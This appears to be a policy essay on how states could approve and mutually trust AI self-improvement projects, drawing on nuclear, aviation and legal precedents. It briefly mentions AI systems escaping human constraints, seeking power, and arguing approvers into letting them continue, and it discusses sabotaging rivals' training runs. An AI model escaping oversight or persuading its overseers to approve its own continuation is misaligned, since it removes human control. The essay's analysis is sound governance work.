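The weakness of this arrangement was that it could miss undeclared material. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been running a secret weapons programme while the IAEA checked the material Iraq reported. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1995) describes how the war's aftermath exposed the limits of safeguards. Nuclear Engineering International explains that the IAEA must be able to verify that a state's declarations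 are both complete and correct. Since 1997 states have been able to accept an additional protocol that gives inspectors wider access, but they don't have to.

An AI regulator could keep accounts of chips and computing time, and inspectors could compare them with electricity use and machine logs to help find undeclared training runs. These checks would reveal much less about whether the agents in a declared run were safe, so the international agency would still need to test models.

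### ICAO's audits of national authorities

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, has audited its member states' aviation authorities since 1999. Its auditors work through a standard list of questions about a country's laws, staff, licensing, inspections and handling of safety problems, but do not certify aircraft. ICAO publishes the country's score, which is the percentage of applicable questions with a satisfactory answer.

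ICAO cannot ground an airline, but other governments can act on its findings. After a 2015 ICAO audit of Thailand found a significant safety concern, Japan and South Korea stopped Thai airlines from adding flights. Thailand then reassessed its airlines, and ICAO withdrew the warning in October 2017. The audit was effective because countries that Thai airlines wanted to fly to were prepared to act on it.

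But the United States had long scored well above the world average, and its regulator still failed to understand MCAS. A high score is good evidence that an authority can do its job, but much weaker evidence that it reviewed a particular aircraft properly. The same would be true of an AI regulator with excellent laws and a hundred trained examiners.

### Certifying countries instead of companies

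*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes applying ICAO's approach to AI. States would create an International AI Organization to set minimum standards and certify that each country's regulation meets them. It would not certify companies or individual projects. Having national regulators deal with the laboratories would keep foreign inspectors away from most trade secrets and allow a quick response to a breach.

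Countries would enforce the standards through trade. Each participant would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from an uncertified country, and could also refuse to sell that country advanced chips. The organization could make these bans a condition of certification, so a government that spared a violator would risk its own certificate. States would then have to act together to avoid enforcement, which treaties usually achieve only through joint action.

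The organization could monitor companies directly in countries with small regulators, if the government asked. Trager and colleagues would put frontier states, other states, technical experts and civil society on its board. They suggest that a smaller group of countries could begin without waiting for the rest.

Under this plan, the national regulator would still approve each project. The international body could withdraw a country's certificate, but a company would not need the body's consent before putting a thousand agents to work on a new model. If the regulator approved one dangerous project under an otherwise sound system, the international body might find out too late. Spot checks would help, and for the largest projects they would probably have to happen before the work began.

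The proposal also covers only civilian AI, which excludes systems built under a state's direct authority for sensitive purposes such as defence or intelligence. A government could therefore move a self-improvement project outside the scheme by taking it over. Trade bans against the United States or China would also be expensive, because most other countries buy products that use American or Chinese AI.

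### What the AI institutes' joint tests showed

Reliance also requires regulators to get similar results from similar tests. Government AI institutes from nine countries and the European Union have been working on this since November 2024, in what is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The United States and the United Kingdom are members, but China is not.

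In the first exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes all tested Llama-3.1 405B, an open model from Meta. On a set of school mathematics problems, Singapore reported 89.9%, the United Kingdom 94.8% and the United States 96.4%. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), as the group was then called, traced the gap to differences in how the institutes' software read the answers and limited their length. The institutes found these differences only by sharing code and logs. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%. If a law had required extra safeguards for any model scoring above 93%, the British and American results would have triggered them, but Singapore's first result would not have.

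A reading test produced a larger disagreement, which came from differences in method rather than a mistake. The British testers reported a score of 73.3, Singapore's 77.5 and the Americans 82.7. The Americans had asked the model to reason step by step and spent more time refining its instructions. A regulator looking for dangerous abilities wants to know the best a model can do, so a low score from a tester who made little effort is weak evidence that the model lacks them.

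The third exercise, run in 2025, tested agents, which are closer to what someone approving self-improvement would have to judge. One part covered fraud and leaks of private information. Seah and colleagues report that human reviewers sometimes disagreed about the same record of an agent's actions. They had to decide, for instance, whether it is safe to send someone's personal data to a doctor without removing the name. Two AI models also acted as judges. Depending on the language, one disagreed with the human reviewers in 15% to 36% of cases and the other in 23% to 41%, and both were usually more lenient than the reviewers.

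Luck made a large difference in the hacking tests run by the British, European and Australian institutes. On the easier of the two tests, one model solved 57% of the tasks on some attempts but not on others, and the other model did so on 49%. An agent with a 10% chance of success on each attempt has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts (1 − 0.9¹⁰). One institute could honestly report 10% and another 65% for the same agent unless they agreed whether to count the share of attempts that succeed or any success in ten attempts.

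Some of the results were encouraging. Changing the agent's instructions or removing one of its tools had no significant effect on success in the hacking tests. Five attempts per task gave nearly as much certainty as ten, which could halve the cost of a repeat assessment. But those tests used open models that every institute could run for itself. A foreign institute would need the developer's permission to test an unreleased model.

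The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed its first common guidance in July 2026, but the guidance covers less than an approver would need. *Best Practice* (2026) addresses automatically graded tests of models but not how to interpret the results. It also excludes tests of agents, safeguards and how a model tends to behave. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says members will turn to agents next.

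NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) states that the American institute will use the network to "advocate for U.S. interests" as well as for good measurement. That does not make the results wrong, but a country outside the network would want to see the data.

### A Chinese proposal with two levels of review

The five-level scheme that Huxiu published on 15 July 2026 would reserve international review for the most dangerous work. It is not Chinese government policy. At the second level, developers would have to isolate the system and keep logs. The third level would add resource limits and compulsory outside tests. The fourth would require a special licence, presumably from a national regulator, and continuous audits. The fifth would require a joint international assessment of every experiment.

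This division uses scarce experts well, because they would repeat an assessment only where a mistake could do the most harm. Outside bodies would have substantive access to models, and developers would keep logs that nobody could alter, so international reviewers would have evidence to check. The scheme would also separate the stages of self-improvement so that no single system both proposed a change and judged the result.

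The scheme relies on national regulators to assign each project to the right level. If a regulator classifies a project as level four, the international reviewers never see it, and a government eager to protect its leading laboratory would have more reason to get this finding wrong than any other. Requiring regulators to notify the international body of every level-four licence, and letting that body reclassify projects, would largely solve this problem.

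### When reliance is reasonable

Aviation, nuclear safeguards and the joint AI tests suggest seven conditions for relying on a national regulator. AI regulators meet few of them.

| Condition for reliance | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| The regulator can examine unreleased models and refuse permission | Mostly unmet; no known national law requires a permit for AI self-improvement |
| It does enough of its own testing to challenge the developer | Partly met; government institutes test some models, often with the developer's cooperation |
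| It is independent of the developer and of its own government's commercial aims | Doubtful in states that want their laboratories to lead |
| Regulators get comparable results from the same tests | Partly met for automated tests, much less for agents |
| An international body can see the evidence and repeat part of the work without notice | Unmet; no body has this power |
| Someone can look for undeclared projects | Unmet, apart from what intelligence agencies find |
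| A country can withdraw its trust quickly | Met for products on its own market, unmet for research abroad |

Today one institute can reasonably accept another's score on a public test if it also receives the code and logs, but it has much less reason to accept another's finding that a company may safely let agents design their successors. China could ground the 737 MAX in its own airspace within a day of the second crash, but no country can keep out the effects of a research project that goes wrong in another country's data centre.

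An international agency could start by repeating the assessment of every large self-improvement project, which would be feasible while there are only a few. It could then repeat less of the assessment work in countries whose regulators' findings kept matching its own, much as the IAEA considers a state's record when it plans inspections.

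## Why rival states distrust approvals given in each other's laboratories

No international agency yet assesses large self-improvement projects, so the United States and China have only each other's approvals to judge by. Suppose an American regulator reviews a plan to let AI agents design their successors, honestly concludes that it is safe and issues a licence. To officials in Beijing, the licence means that the project is about to start and that competent people expect it to work. A more careful review would worry them more, because the project is then more likely to succeed.

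Even if a rival state accepts that an approval took place, it has three reasons to distrust the decision. The approver may not be independent, may apply a different standard, and may be unwilling to refuse a project when refusal would make its country lose the lead.

### Independence, standards and the will to refuse

Each side can point to evidence that the other's approver would not be independent. In a September 2026 essay, the Chinese commentator Zhou Li writes that the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, has been encouraging leading AI companies to discuss putting about 5% of their shares into a vehicle the government chooses. The government would then have a stake in the projects it licensed. American officials have at least as much reason to doubt a Chinese approver, because nobody outside the leading Chinese companies knows who approves their internal research, and the government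 that would license that research also wants China to lead.

Standards would differ even between well-meaning approvers. At an AI safety event in October 2026, a working group that included the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer tried to list the conditions for starting RSI. One participant withdrew because he could not imagine a reasonable list. The others filled a spreadsheet with conditions ranging from fixing security holes to ensuring that the resulting AI would not take over most of the universe with space probes. Conitzer thinks they disagreed because they were imagining different outcomes. If people who share a concern about safety cannot agree on a standard, two competing governments are unlikely to choose the same one independently.

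Conitzer also worries that human approvers will let the process continue because an AI system argues that it is safe. If an American approver relied on an American model's argument, China would have to trust both the approver and the model.

An approver's willingness to refuse is the hardest quality to demonstrate in advance. An approver that has turned down ten minor projects has done little to show that it would turn down one that could decide which country leads. Neither government is known to have stopped a laboratory from automating its research, so neither has a record that would reassure the other.

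### Conitzer's game

Conitzer uses game theory to ask when a company or country should start RSI if a rival faces the same choice. Each player either proceeds or holds back. Proceeding brings a benefit of 1 to only the player that does it, but causes expected damage r to both. In the first version of the game, the risks add up, so each player suffers 2r if both proceed. In the second version, RSI either always ends in disaster or never does, so a second project adds no expected damage.

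The table gives the payoff to one state.

| Case | Both proceed | Only this state proceeds | Only its rival proceeds | Neither proceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risks add up | 1 − 2r | 1 − r | −r | 0 |
| r = 1/4 | 1/2 | 3/4 | −1/4 | 0 |
| r = 3/4 | −1/2 | 1/4 | −3/4 | 0 |
| r = 3/2 | −2 | −1/2 | −3/2 | 0 |
| Risks don't add up | 1 − r | 1 − r | −r | 0 |
| r = 3/2 | −1/2 | −1/2 | −3/2 | 0 |

When the two states' risks add together, proceeding changes a state's own payoff by 1 − r, whatever its rival does. At r = 1/4, both states proceed and both gain. At r = 3/2, neither should proceed, even alone. At r = 3/4, as at any r between 1/2 and 1, they are in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each does better by proceeding, but when both proceed, each gets −1/2 instead of the 0 it would get if neither did.

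When the risks aren't additive and r = 3/2, each state does best by matching its rival. If the rival holds back, holding back gives 0 and proceeding gives −1/2. If the rival proceeds, holding back gives −3/2 and proceeding gives −1/2. It is therefore stable for both states to hold back, and also for both to proceed. Game theorists call this a Stag Hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all cooperate.

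Conitzer compares the situation to two neighbours in a duplex that may be extremely flammable. Neither would light candles if they lived there alone. But if one neighbour is lighting them anyway, the other may as well enjoy candles too, since a flammable house will burn down either way. He suggests that they could end up in this absurd position through habit, because they had always lit small candles and carried on when only large ones were on sale. AI developers are similarly used to everyone pushing ahead.

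#### What a trusted approver would change

Conitzer's players have no approvers, but one is easy to add to the Stag Hunt. Suppose a state thinks its rival will proceed with probability p. At r = 3/2, proceeding gives the state −1/2 whatever the rival does, while holding back gives it −(3/2)p on average, so holding back is better if p is below 1/3. The state therefore has to believe that the rival's approver would refuse with a probability above 2/3. At r = 3, a probability above 1/3 would be enough. In general, holding back is better if p is below 1 − 1/r, so states that agree the danger is greater need less trust in each other.

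They do have to agree about the danger. Suppose the American approver puts r at 3/2 and the Chinese approver puts it at 1/4. China then gains by its own standard from proceeding, whatever the United States does. An American government that knows this will also proceed, because it prefers −1/2 to −3/2. Even an honest and independent Chinese approver would not help the Americans, because it would say yes by its own standard.

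In the Prisoner's Dilemma, trusting the other side's approver is not enough to stop a state from proceeding. Even if the United States were certain that China would refuse, it would still gain 1/4 by proceeding. The two approvals have to depend on each other, so that neither state can proceed alone. Each state then gets −1/2 if both proceed and 0 if neither does, so both prefer that neither proceeds.

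Conitzer assigns a rival's success a value of zero and says that a different value would not affect his argument, but it can change the game when states are competing to lead. Suppose each state loses 1 whenever the other proceeds. If r = 1/4 and the risks add together, each state now gets −1/2 when both proceed, and a project that seemed worthwhile for everyone becomes a Prisoner's Dilemma. An approver can reduce r by demanding better safeguards, but it cannot remove a state's loss when its rival pulls ahead.

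The model treats starting RSI as pressing a button, which Conitzer admits is a convenient abstraction. He adds that governments could make the decision more clear-cut by defining a red line. His numbers are illustrative, and he doubts that anyone understands the risks well enough to measure r.

### Anthropic's conditional offer and how China received it

In *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, Anthropic made an offer that resembles the cooperative outcome of the Stag Hunt. The company expected that, if systems existed to verify a slowdown, it "would slow down or temporarily pause" if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. This was a statement of expectation rather than a promise, and the verification systems do not exist. Fortune (2026) reported that the company was urging an industrywide pause, which went further than Anthropic's wording.

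Anthropic wrote that such a pause would be difficult to arrange because training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and a developer that continued in secret could take the lead. The company cited the American–Soviet treaty on intermediate-range missiles as evidence that verification is possible, but noted that such arrangements took decades to build. It also wrote that a credible pause must specify "who adjudicates", but did not propose anyone. If the American and Chinese governments each adjudicated for their own companies, all three doubts would apply to every decision to resume work.

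Five researchers at a Fudan University centre for AI governance in Shanghai responded to Anthropic's offer within two weeks. Their paper, *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), argues that the offer cannot be separated from the company's interests. Anthropic had confidentially filed to sell shares three days before publishing the offer, at a valuation close to $1 trillion. Publishing evidence of danger also advertised its technical lead to investors. Its chief executive had not signed the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, and the company released two more advanced models five days after making the offer.

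The Fudan researchers' more serious objection is to Anthropic's ties to the American state. They cite its sales to national security agencies and the engineers it reportedly placed with the NSA, and point out that the limits that led to its dispute with the Pentagon do not cover other military and intelligence uses abroad. In May 2026, eight other American technology companies agreed to put their AI on the Pentagon's classified networks. The researchers conclude that a pause led by companies risks becoming a tool of competition between states.

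American critics also suspected that Anthropic was insincere, though the timing of the share sale does not show that it was. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, accused the company of seeking government intervention to protect its own position. Even if every Anthropic employee were sincere, the security ties would matter to a Chinese official, who would see a supplier to American intelligence asking Chinese laboratories to stop.

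Many people in China also doubt the danger, or think the state could deal with it. The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026) suggests that Beijing might respond to a rogue AI by shutting it down, blacking out the internet and arresting those responsible. An official who believed this would see little reason to let a foreigner decide when Chinese research may continue.

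### The *Qiushi* essay

Beijing's view had become more complicated by November. On 16 November *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay by Qing Yuan (2026) about the practical challenges of global AI governance. Qing writes that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. In an intelligence explosion, Qing adds, AI could develop goals people did not intend and might even threaten human survival, and no country can control such risks alone.

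That is close to the reasoning behind American and European calls for a slowdown, but Qing does not ask for one. jacquesthibs (2026) writes in *Trump on superintelligence* that some readers may take the essay as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy.

Qing also says that foreign approvals are hard to trust because countries have no basis for recognizing each other's standards for auditing algorithms or classifying risks. Falling trust between the great powers also makes joint risk assessment difficult, which Qing blames on unnamed countries that impose export controls and form exclusive clubs outside the United Nations. Qing calls for safety limits that no one may cross, but also defends each state's right to choose its own form of regulation, without a "single regulatory template". Qing says governments should first build trust through less sensitive work, such as disaster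 relief and public health.

A limit that binds everyone would be hard to combine with each state's right to regulate in its own way. If China alone decided whether a Chinese project had crossed the limit, the United States would again have to trust a Chinese approval.

### American doubts about China

In *How China Thinks About AI*, Thompson (2026) describes an argument he often hears from people in the American AI industry. They say the United States must slow down before it builds something it cannot control, but can't slow down unless China does. Because they believe China won't, they conclude that the United States can't either. Thompson observes that people who make this argument often admit they are not experts on China.

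The claim that China won't slow down is partly self-fulfilling. In the Stag Hunt, a state that expects its rival to proceed will proceed too, which confirms the rival's fears. The evidence about China is mixed. In September its authorities issued a third version of their AI safety framework, which covers loss of control (张, 2026, *米埃勒：AI若有20%的概率毁灭人类，我们该怎么办？*, "Miailhe: if AI has a 20% chance of destroying humanity, what should we do?"). But Chinese developers are also pursuing self-improvement. Z.ai wants its next model to be "fully self-training", jacquesthibs reports, and Tencent's chief AI scientist has called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea".

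Representative Ro Khanna wrote to the heads of DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI to ask whether they were developing self-improving systems or intended to, and what safeguards they would use, according to IANS's *US lawmaker warns of catastrophic AI risks* (2026). He also asked about emergency shutdown, testing and international verification. The letters show how little an American legislator can learn about Chinese approvals from public sources. Even full answers would come from the companies themselves, and his planned bill would not rely on them. In the bill, he asks the administration to pursue enforceable agreements and to use export controls to deter China from building dangerous AI, according to Stan (2026), in *'Civilizational extinction risk': Khanna's Human Control Over AI Act*.

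### Threatening the project instead of trusting the approver

If neither side can trust the other's approvals, each might threaten to disable the other's projects. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that states will make such threats anyway. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after nuclear mutual assured destruction.

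They reason that a rival's superintelligence project threatens a state's survival because the rival could either lose control of the AI, which would endanger everyone, or keep control and gain overwhelming power. A state that sees such a project coming will therefore act before it succeeds, for example by sabotaging the training run or attacking the data centre. They expect that an American crash programme would typically lead to extreme escalation and that, in the worst foreseeable case, everyone would die.

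On this view, it hardly matters who approved the project. Even a perfect approver could only prevent loss of control. Making the project safer would make it more likely that the state running it would dominate its rival, and the rival would still have a reason to attack.

The threat of sabotage could still lead states to hold back even if they don't trust each other. In Conitzer's Prisoner's Dilemma at r = 3/4, a state gains only 1/4 by proceeding. If it would lose more than that to sabotage on average, it would do better to hold back.

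*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) sets out demanding conditions for this kind of deterrence. States must communicate clear red lines to each other, be able to monitor them, and be able and willing to carry out the threat. Security at the laboratories must be strong enough to keep models from terrorists and criminals, but weak enough for a rival government to watch the work and sabotage it. A large training run may be easy to sabotage, but AI self-improvement can advance through many small experiments, with no obvious moment to strike.

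Domestic approval could make a rival state more suspicious of an AI project. OpenAI's own rules require strong protection against theft and tampering once a model reaches its High capability threshold, and a sensible regulator would require the same. Each improvement in security would make it harder for the rival to see the project or disable it, so safety measures could look like preparations for a race.

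*Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that deterrence works only if the important decision-makers already believe in it, and there may always be one who doesn't. Deterrence would probably be temporary, because better chips and algorithms would make dangerous projects easier to carry out. A sabotage campaign could also escalate towards nuclear war, although an unrestrained race carries that danger too. If the stand-off lasted for years, states would want AI systems that strongly favoured their own side and policed rivals, which might make those systems more likely to seek power and escape control.

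These are good reasons not to make sabotage the main safeguard. But Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang point out that a government may fear a rival's success as much as the rival's failure, a problem that better approval procedures cannot solve.

### Four ways to make an approval more credible

The US and Chinese governments have started to talk, though not about approving research. *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* (2026) reports that by mid-September they had held no official AI talks since 2024, despite agreeing in May to restart them. Sam Altman told *Fortune* on 12 September that a deal would be "like a one-page document".

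On 26 September the US and Chinese governments announced a channel for handling AI-related incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Each country would presumably involve its own people, so the agreement gives neither any say over the other's decisions.

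#### Advance notice

The incident channel could carry advance notice of approved projects as well as news of accidents. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1988 to give each other at least 24 hours' notice of strategic missile launches, with the date, the launch area and the area of impact. A notice about an AI project could give its starting date, its computing power and the authority that approved it.

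Advance notice would prevent some surprises and false alarms, but it would not resolve any of the three doubts. It could make matters worse, because a rival that learned of a project a month early could speed up its own project or prepare to sabotage the announced one. The country in the lead would probably refuse to describe its methods, and either country might refuse to report military projects.

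#### Matched approvals

Under **matched approvals**, each country's approver would review its own country's project, but neither approval would take effect without the other. This would address the fear that an approver will not refuse when refusing means losing the lead, because one refusal would stop both projects. Each side would learn roughly when the other was ready and how large its project was, without seeing the other's code.

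Deciding what counts as a match is difficult. If an American project were ready in January and a Chinese one in July, the American company would have to wait six months, and Washington would probably refuse. If both projects had to use the same amount of computing power, the country with fewer chips would benefit. If each could use whatever it had, that country would be agreeing to fall further behind. The country that was behind could also refuse every project to hold the leader back. Matching would not fix low standards either, since two careless approvers could allow two dangerous projects to start at the same time.

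#### Observers from the other side

**Observers** from a rival state could attend the review, hear the objections and see whether the approver took them seriously. They would not have to examine the laboratory, as on-site inspectors would. They would learn a good deal about the approver's independence and standard, but less about its willingness to refuse, because it might behave better while a rival was watching.

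Serious reviews cover the methods that both countries most want to hide. In June 2026 the American government barred even Anthropic's foreign employees from the company's newest models, so it would be unlikely to invite a Chinese official to a meeting about their successors. China would have the same reason to exclude Americans. Both countries might accept a more modest version, in which their approvers judge the same fictional application and compare their reasons. That would expose differences in their standards without revealing a real project.

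#### A neutral approver

Experts from a neutral country such as Singapore or Switzerland would have no lead in AI to protect. They could examine both sides' projects and tell each government only whether the other's projects had passed. If both governments trusted the experts, this would resolve all three doubts.

Finding a neutral state would be hard. After the Korean War, the UN Command nominated Sweden and Switzerland to help supervise the armistice, and North Korea and China nominated Poland and Czechoslovakia. The UN Command came to see the Polish and Czechoslovak members as partisan and ended the inspections in the South in 1956. Today almost any country with enough AI expertise depends on American chips, Chinese trade or both, so the American or Chinese government could put pressure on it.

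Both powers would also object in principle. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that in Shenzhen, President Trump opposed global rules that he said could constrain AI, while President Xi Jinping urged the two countries to coordinate on safety. Two governments can coordinate without either obeying a third party, and the *Qiushi* essay's defence of national regulation suggests that China, too, would resist having to obey one.

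| Remedy | What the rival would learn | Doubts it would ease | What the United States would probably refuse | What China would probably refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advance notice | Date, size and approving authority | None directly | Notice of military projects or new methods | The same |
| Matched approvals | When the other side is ready, and the size of its project | Will to refuse | Waiting for a slower rival | Terms that preserve an American lead in chips |
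| Observers | How the approver reasons | Independence and standard | Chinese officials in reviews of unreleased models | American officials in the same position |
| Neutral approver | Whether the project passed | All three, if both sides trust it | A foreign veto over American companies | A foreign standard imposed on Chinese regulators |

A neutral state could play a smaller part by holding the two approvals without judging either project. Iran and the United States used a similar arrangement to end the hostage crisis in January 1981, when they had no diplomatic relations. The United States moved nearly $8 billion of frozen Iranian assets into an account at the Bank of England in the name of Algeria's central bank. The money was released only after Algeria certified that the 52 American hostages had left Iran. For AI, each government would deposit its approval with the neutral state, which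 would release both on the same day or neither. The neutral state would need no AI expertise and would see no secrets, so both powers might accept this arrangement more easily. Each would still have to rely on its rival to judge whether the rival's own project was safe.

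## Whether states without frontier laboratories should have a say

A neutral country that only holds two approvals has no influence over what either permits. Nearly four-fifths of the world's people live outside the United States and China, and most of the countries they live in are third-party states, which host no frontier developer but would bear the risk of a failure. Philosophers and courts have considered what people in that position are owed, though mostly in relation to dangers other than AI.

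### A vote for everyone at risk

*The All-Affected Principle* (Fung and Gray, 2024) opens with a novel in which a billionaire in Texas fires sulphur into the atmosphere to cool the planet. The climate improves in some countries, while others suffer worse storms. Neither Texas nor the US government stops him, and the countries that lose have no lawful way to object. Under the all-affected principle, everyone affected by a decision should be able to influence it, so those countries should have a say. By the same reasoning, states without frontier laboratories should have a say in whether a developer may run AI self-improvement, if it would affect them.

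The philosopher Robert Goodin gave the principle its most demanding form in 2007. A narrower version would give a vote only to people whose lives a decision actually changes, but often nobody knows who they are until the decision has been made. Suppose that approving a project would change only Ana's life and rejecting it would change only Ben's. Then only Ana should vote if the project is going to be approved, and only Ben if it is going to be rejected. Goodin avoids this absurdity by including everyone whom any possible outcome could affect. But any dollar or hour spent on one thing could have gone to someone else, so he concludes that, ideally, almost everyone alive would have a vote on almost every decision, wherever it was made.

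Lagerspetz (2015), in *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle*, thinks this reading is the only coherent one and that it makes the principle useless for its original purpose. The principle was meant to draw boundaries between electorates, and Goodin's version has no boundaries. Lagerspetz also thinks an electorate can be too large. If a decision matters to 1,000 people and a million others vote on it too, the thousand lose control of their own lives. Goodin replies that people with nothing at stake would vote randomly and cancel each other out. Lagerspetz answers that people also vote out of prejudice, or because they misjudge their own interests.

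This objection is much weaker when the danger is human extinction, because everyone is at risk and there is no unaffected million to outvote them. It is stronger for smaller projects. A company that lets ten agents tune a small model affects Peru no more than most business decisions do, and the principle offers no obvious way to draw a line between that project and a dangerous one.

Goodin's later *Proximity Principle, Adieu* (2024) proposes a higher tier of government with authority only over matters that cross borders. Everyone would have one vote for its representatives. Goodin thinks equal votes are fair when a body decides many different things, because each person cares more about some of them than others. A body that ruled only on AI projects would lack that variety, so it might have to weight votes by what each voter stands to lose. Voters would then have a reason to exaggerate their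 stakes.

In *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, Angell and Huseby (2020) defend weighting votes by each voter's stake in the decision. They imagine three people voting on three proposals. Each proposal matters enormously to a different person, who supports it, and slightly to the other two, who oppose it. All three proposals fail if votes count equally but pass if votes are weighted by stake, so weighting gives each person the result that matters most to them.

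If the risk is extinction, everyone's life is at stake, so the simplest weighting would give each country votes in proportion to its population. India would have about 18% of the votes and Iceland almost none, whereas one vote per state would give them equal weight. But governments would cast the votes, and many do not answer to their own people.

A say can also be weaker than a vote. Fung and Gray mention a right to speak in a public body and a duty on decision-makers to review how their decisions affect others. They also describe using the principle more modestly, as a tripwire that alerts people to a possible injustice without settling the remedy. At a minimum, the principle implies that if the United States or China licenses a project that endangers everyone, it should give people abroad some justification.

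### Notice and consultation in international law

International law already recognizes part of the claim that states without frontier laboratories should have a say. A state must use all the means at its disposal to keep activities on its territory from seriously damaging another state's environment. *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay (Argentina v. Uruguay)*, decided by the International Court of Justice in 2010, shows what the affected state can demand.

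Uruguay authorized two pulp mills on a river that forms its border with Argentina. Under a 1975 treaty, it first had to inform a joint river commission, which had 30 days for a preliminary assessment. If the plan might cause significant damage, Uruguay had to notify Argentina, which had 180 days to respond. If Argentina objected, the two states had another 180 days to negotiate, so the full procedure could take 390 days.

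Uruguay approved one mill on 9 October 2003 but sent Argentina the environmental assessment only on 27 October and 7 November. It approved the other in February 2005 and began sending that file in August. The International Court of Justice (2010) held that Uruguay had broken its duties to inform, notify and negotiate. Uruguay argued that the companies had told the commission about their plans, but the court held that this could not replace notice from the state. The court also held that Uruguay could not authorize or build anything, including the foundations, during the consultation.

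Argentina still could not stop the mill. The court said that the duty to negotiate did not require the two states to agree, and held that Uruguay could build at its own risk once the negotiating period had ended. It found that Uruguay had not broken its duties to protect the river. One mill had been operating since 2007, and the court did not order Uruguay to dismantle it. Argentina's remedy was the court's declaration that Uruguay had broken its procedural duties.

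Part of this protection came from the 1975 treaty and would not apply to AI. But customary law binds states without a treaty, and McIntyre explains in *The World Court’s Ongoing Contribution to International Water Law* that the court also considered an environmental impact assessment essential under customary law when a project may cause significant harm across a border. The court left each state to decide what its assessment should contain.

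The Espoo Convention, a 1991 treaty used mainly in Europe, sets out a similar procedure. A government planning a listed activity that is likely to cause significant harm abroad must notify the affected countries no later than it informs its own public. It must give them the assessment, discuss alternatives with them, including not going ahead, and take their comments into account. It then makes the decision itself and sends them its reasons. In 2016 the convention's compliance committee found that Britain should have notified other countries about the Hinkley Point C nuclear plant, because it could not exclude serious harm abroad from a major accident. Britain went ahead with the plant anyway. The finding is a useful precedent for AI because it concerned an unlikely disaster rather than routine pollution. However, the convention does not list AI research, and neither the United States nor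 China is a party.

Rules made for neighbouring states are hard to apply to a danger that affects the whole world. In a unanimous advisory opinion on 23 July 2025, the International Court of Justice rejected some states' argument that the duty to prevent harm did not apply to climate change because it has so many causes and victims. According to *Climate*, a page from the UN's regional information centre (UNRIC), the court affirmed duties to prevent significant environmental damage and to cooperate in good faith. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin's *A landmark climate verdict* adds that states owe the international community as a whole a duty to prevent such harm. A country far from the source of the harm can therefore invoke the duty.

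Small island states led by Vanuatu obtained the International Court of Justice's advisory opinion on climate change without the consent of the largest polluters. According to Norton Rose Fulbright's *The International Court of Justice confirms the obligations and consequences*, they began in September 2021, and the UN General Assembly, where no country has a veto, sent the questions to the court in March 2023. States without frontier laboratories could ask for an opinion on AI in the same way. The ruling would take years and would not be binding. These states would also have to persuade the court to extend rules about environmental damage to a different kind of harm.

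Like the 2001 draft articles on transboundary harm, these rules give third-party states a right to be consulted but no veto.

### Australia and New Zealand against French nuclear tests

In May 1973, Australia and New Zealand sought more than consultation when they asked the International Court of Justice to stop France's atmospheric nuclear tests in the South Pacific. Fallout from the tests had reached both countries. On 22 June the court issued an interim order for France to avoid tests that deposited fallout on their territory. France, which had refused to appear in court, began a new series of tests on 21 July.

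In 1974 France announced several times that it would stop testing in the atmosphere after that year's series. In *Nuclear Tests Case (Australia v. France)* (1974), the International Court of Justice treated these statements as a binding promise. The court found, by nine votes to six, that Australia had in effect achieved its aim and that there was nothing left to decide. It reached the same result for New Zealand, and never decided whether the tests had been lawful. The interim order lapsed, as did Fiji's request to join the cases. In their *Joint Dissenting Opinion*, Onyeama, Dillard and colleagues argued that Australia wanted more than an end to the tests, because it had also asked the court to declare them unlawful.

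France moved its tests underground and continued until 1996. When New Zealand tried to reopen its case in 1995, the court refused because the 1974 judgment had concerned only atmospheric tests. The two countries obtained publicity and a promise that France could not lawfully take back, but no ruling on the tests' legality, no compensation and no control over the testing programme. It is unclear how much the lawsuit influenced France, which could by then test underground. A state facing a similar complaint about AI could promise to end one kind of training run and continue its research through smaller experiments.

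Many states without frontier laboratories would face the objection that Judge André Gros raised against Australia. Australia had earlier allowed Britain to test nuclear weapons on its soil, and Gros thought it could not hold France to a different standard. A government that hosts data centres for American laboratories, or pays for their newest models, could get the same response if it objected to their self-improvement work.

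### What governments asked for in 2026

In September 2026, Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, told reporters that if three heads of arms companies had said they were losing control of their products, the government would have intervened (Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026)). But the AI companies that worried him were American, so Norway had no power to intervene. Within a week, he and President Alexander Stubb of Finland published the *Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*.

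The list of signatories published by the President of Finland covers 20 countries with about 500 million people, or 6% of humanity. Eleven are European, and five are wholly or partly in Asia: Bahrain, Kazakhstan, Singapore, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. The other four are Kenya, South Africa, Australia and Canada. No country in Latin America or the Caribbean signed. Ursula von der Leyen signed for the European Commission, which regulates a market of 450 million people.

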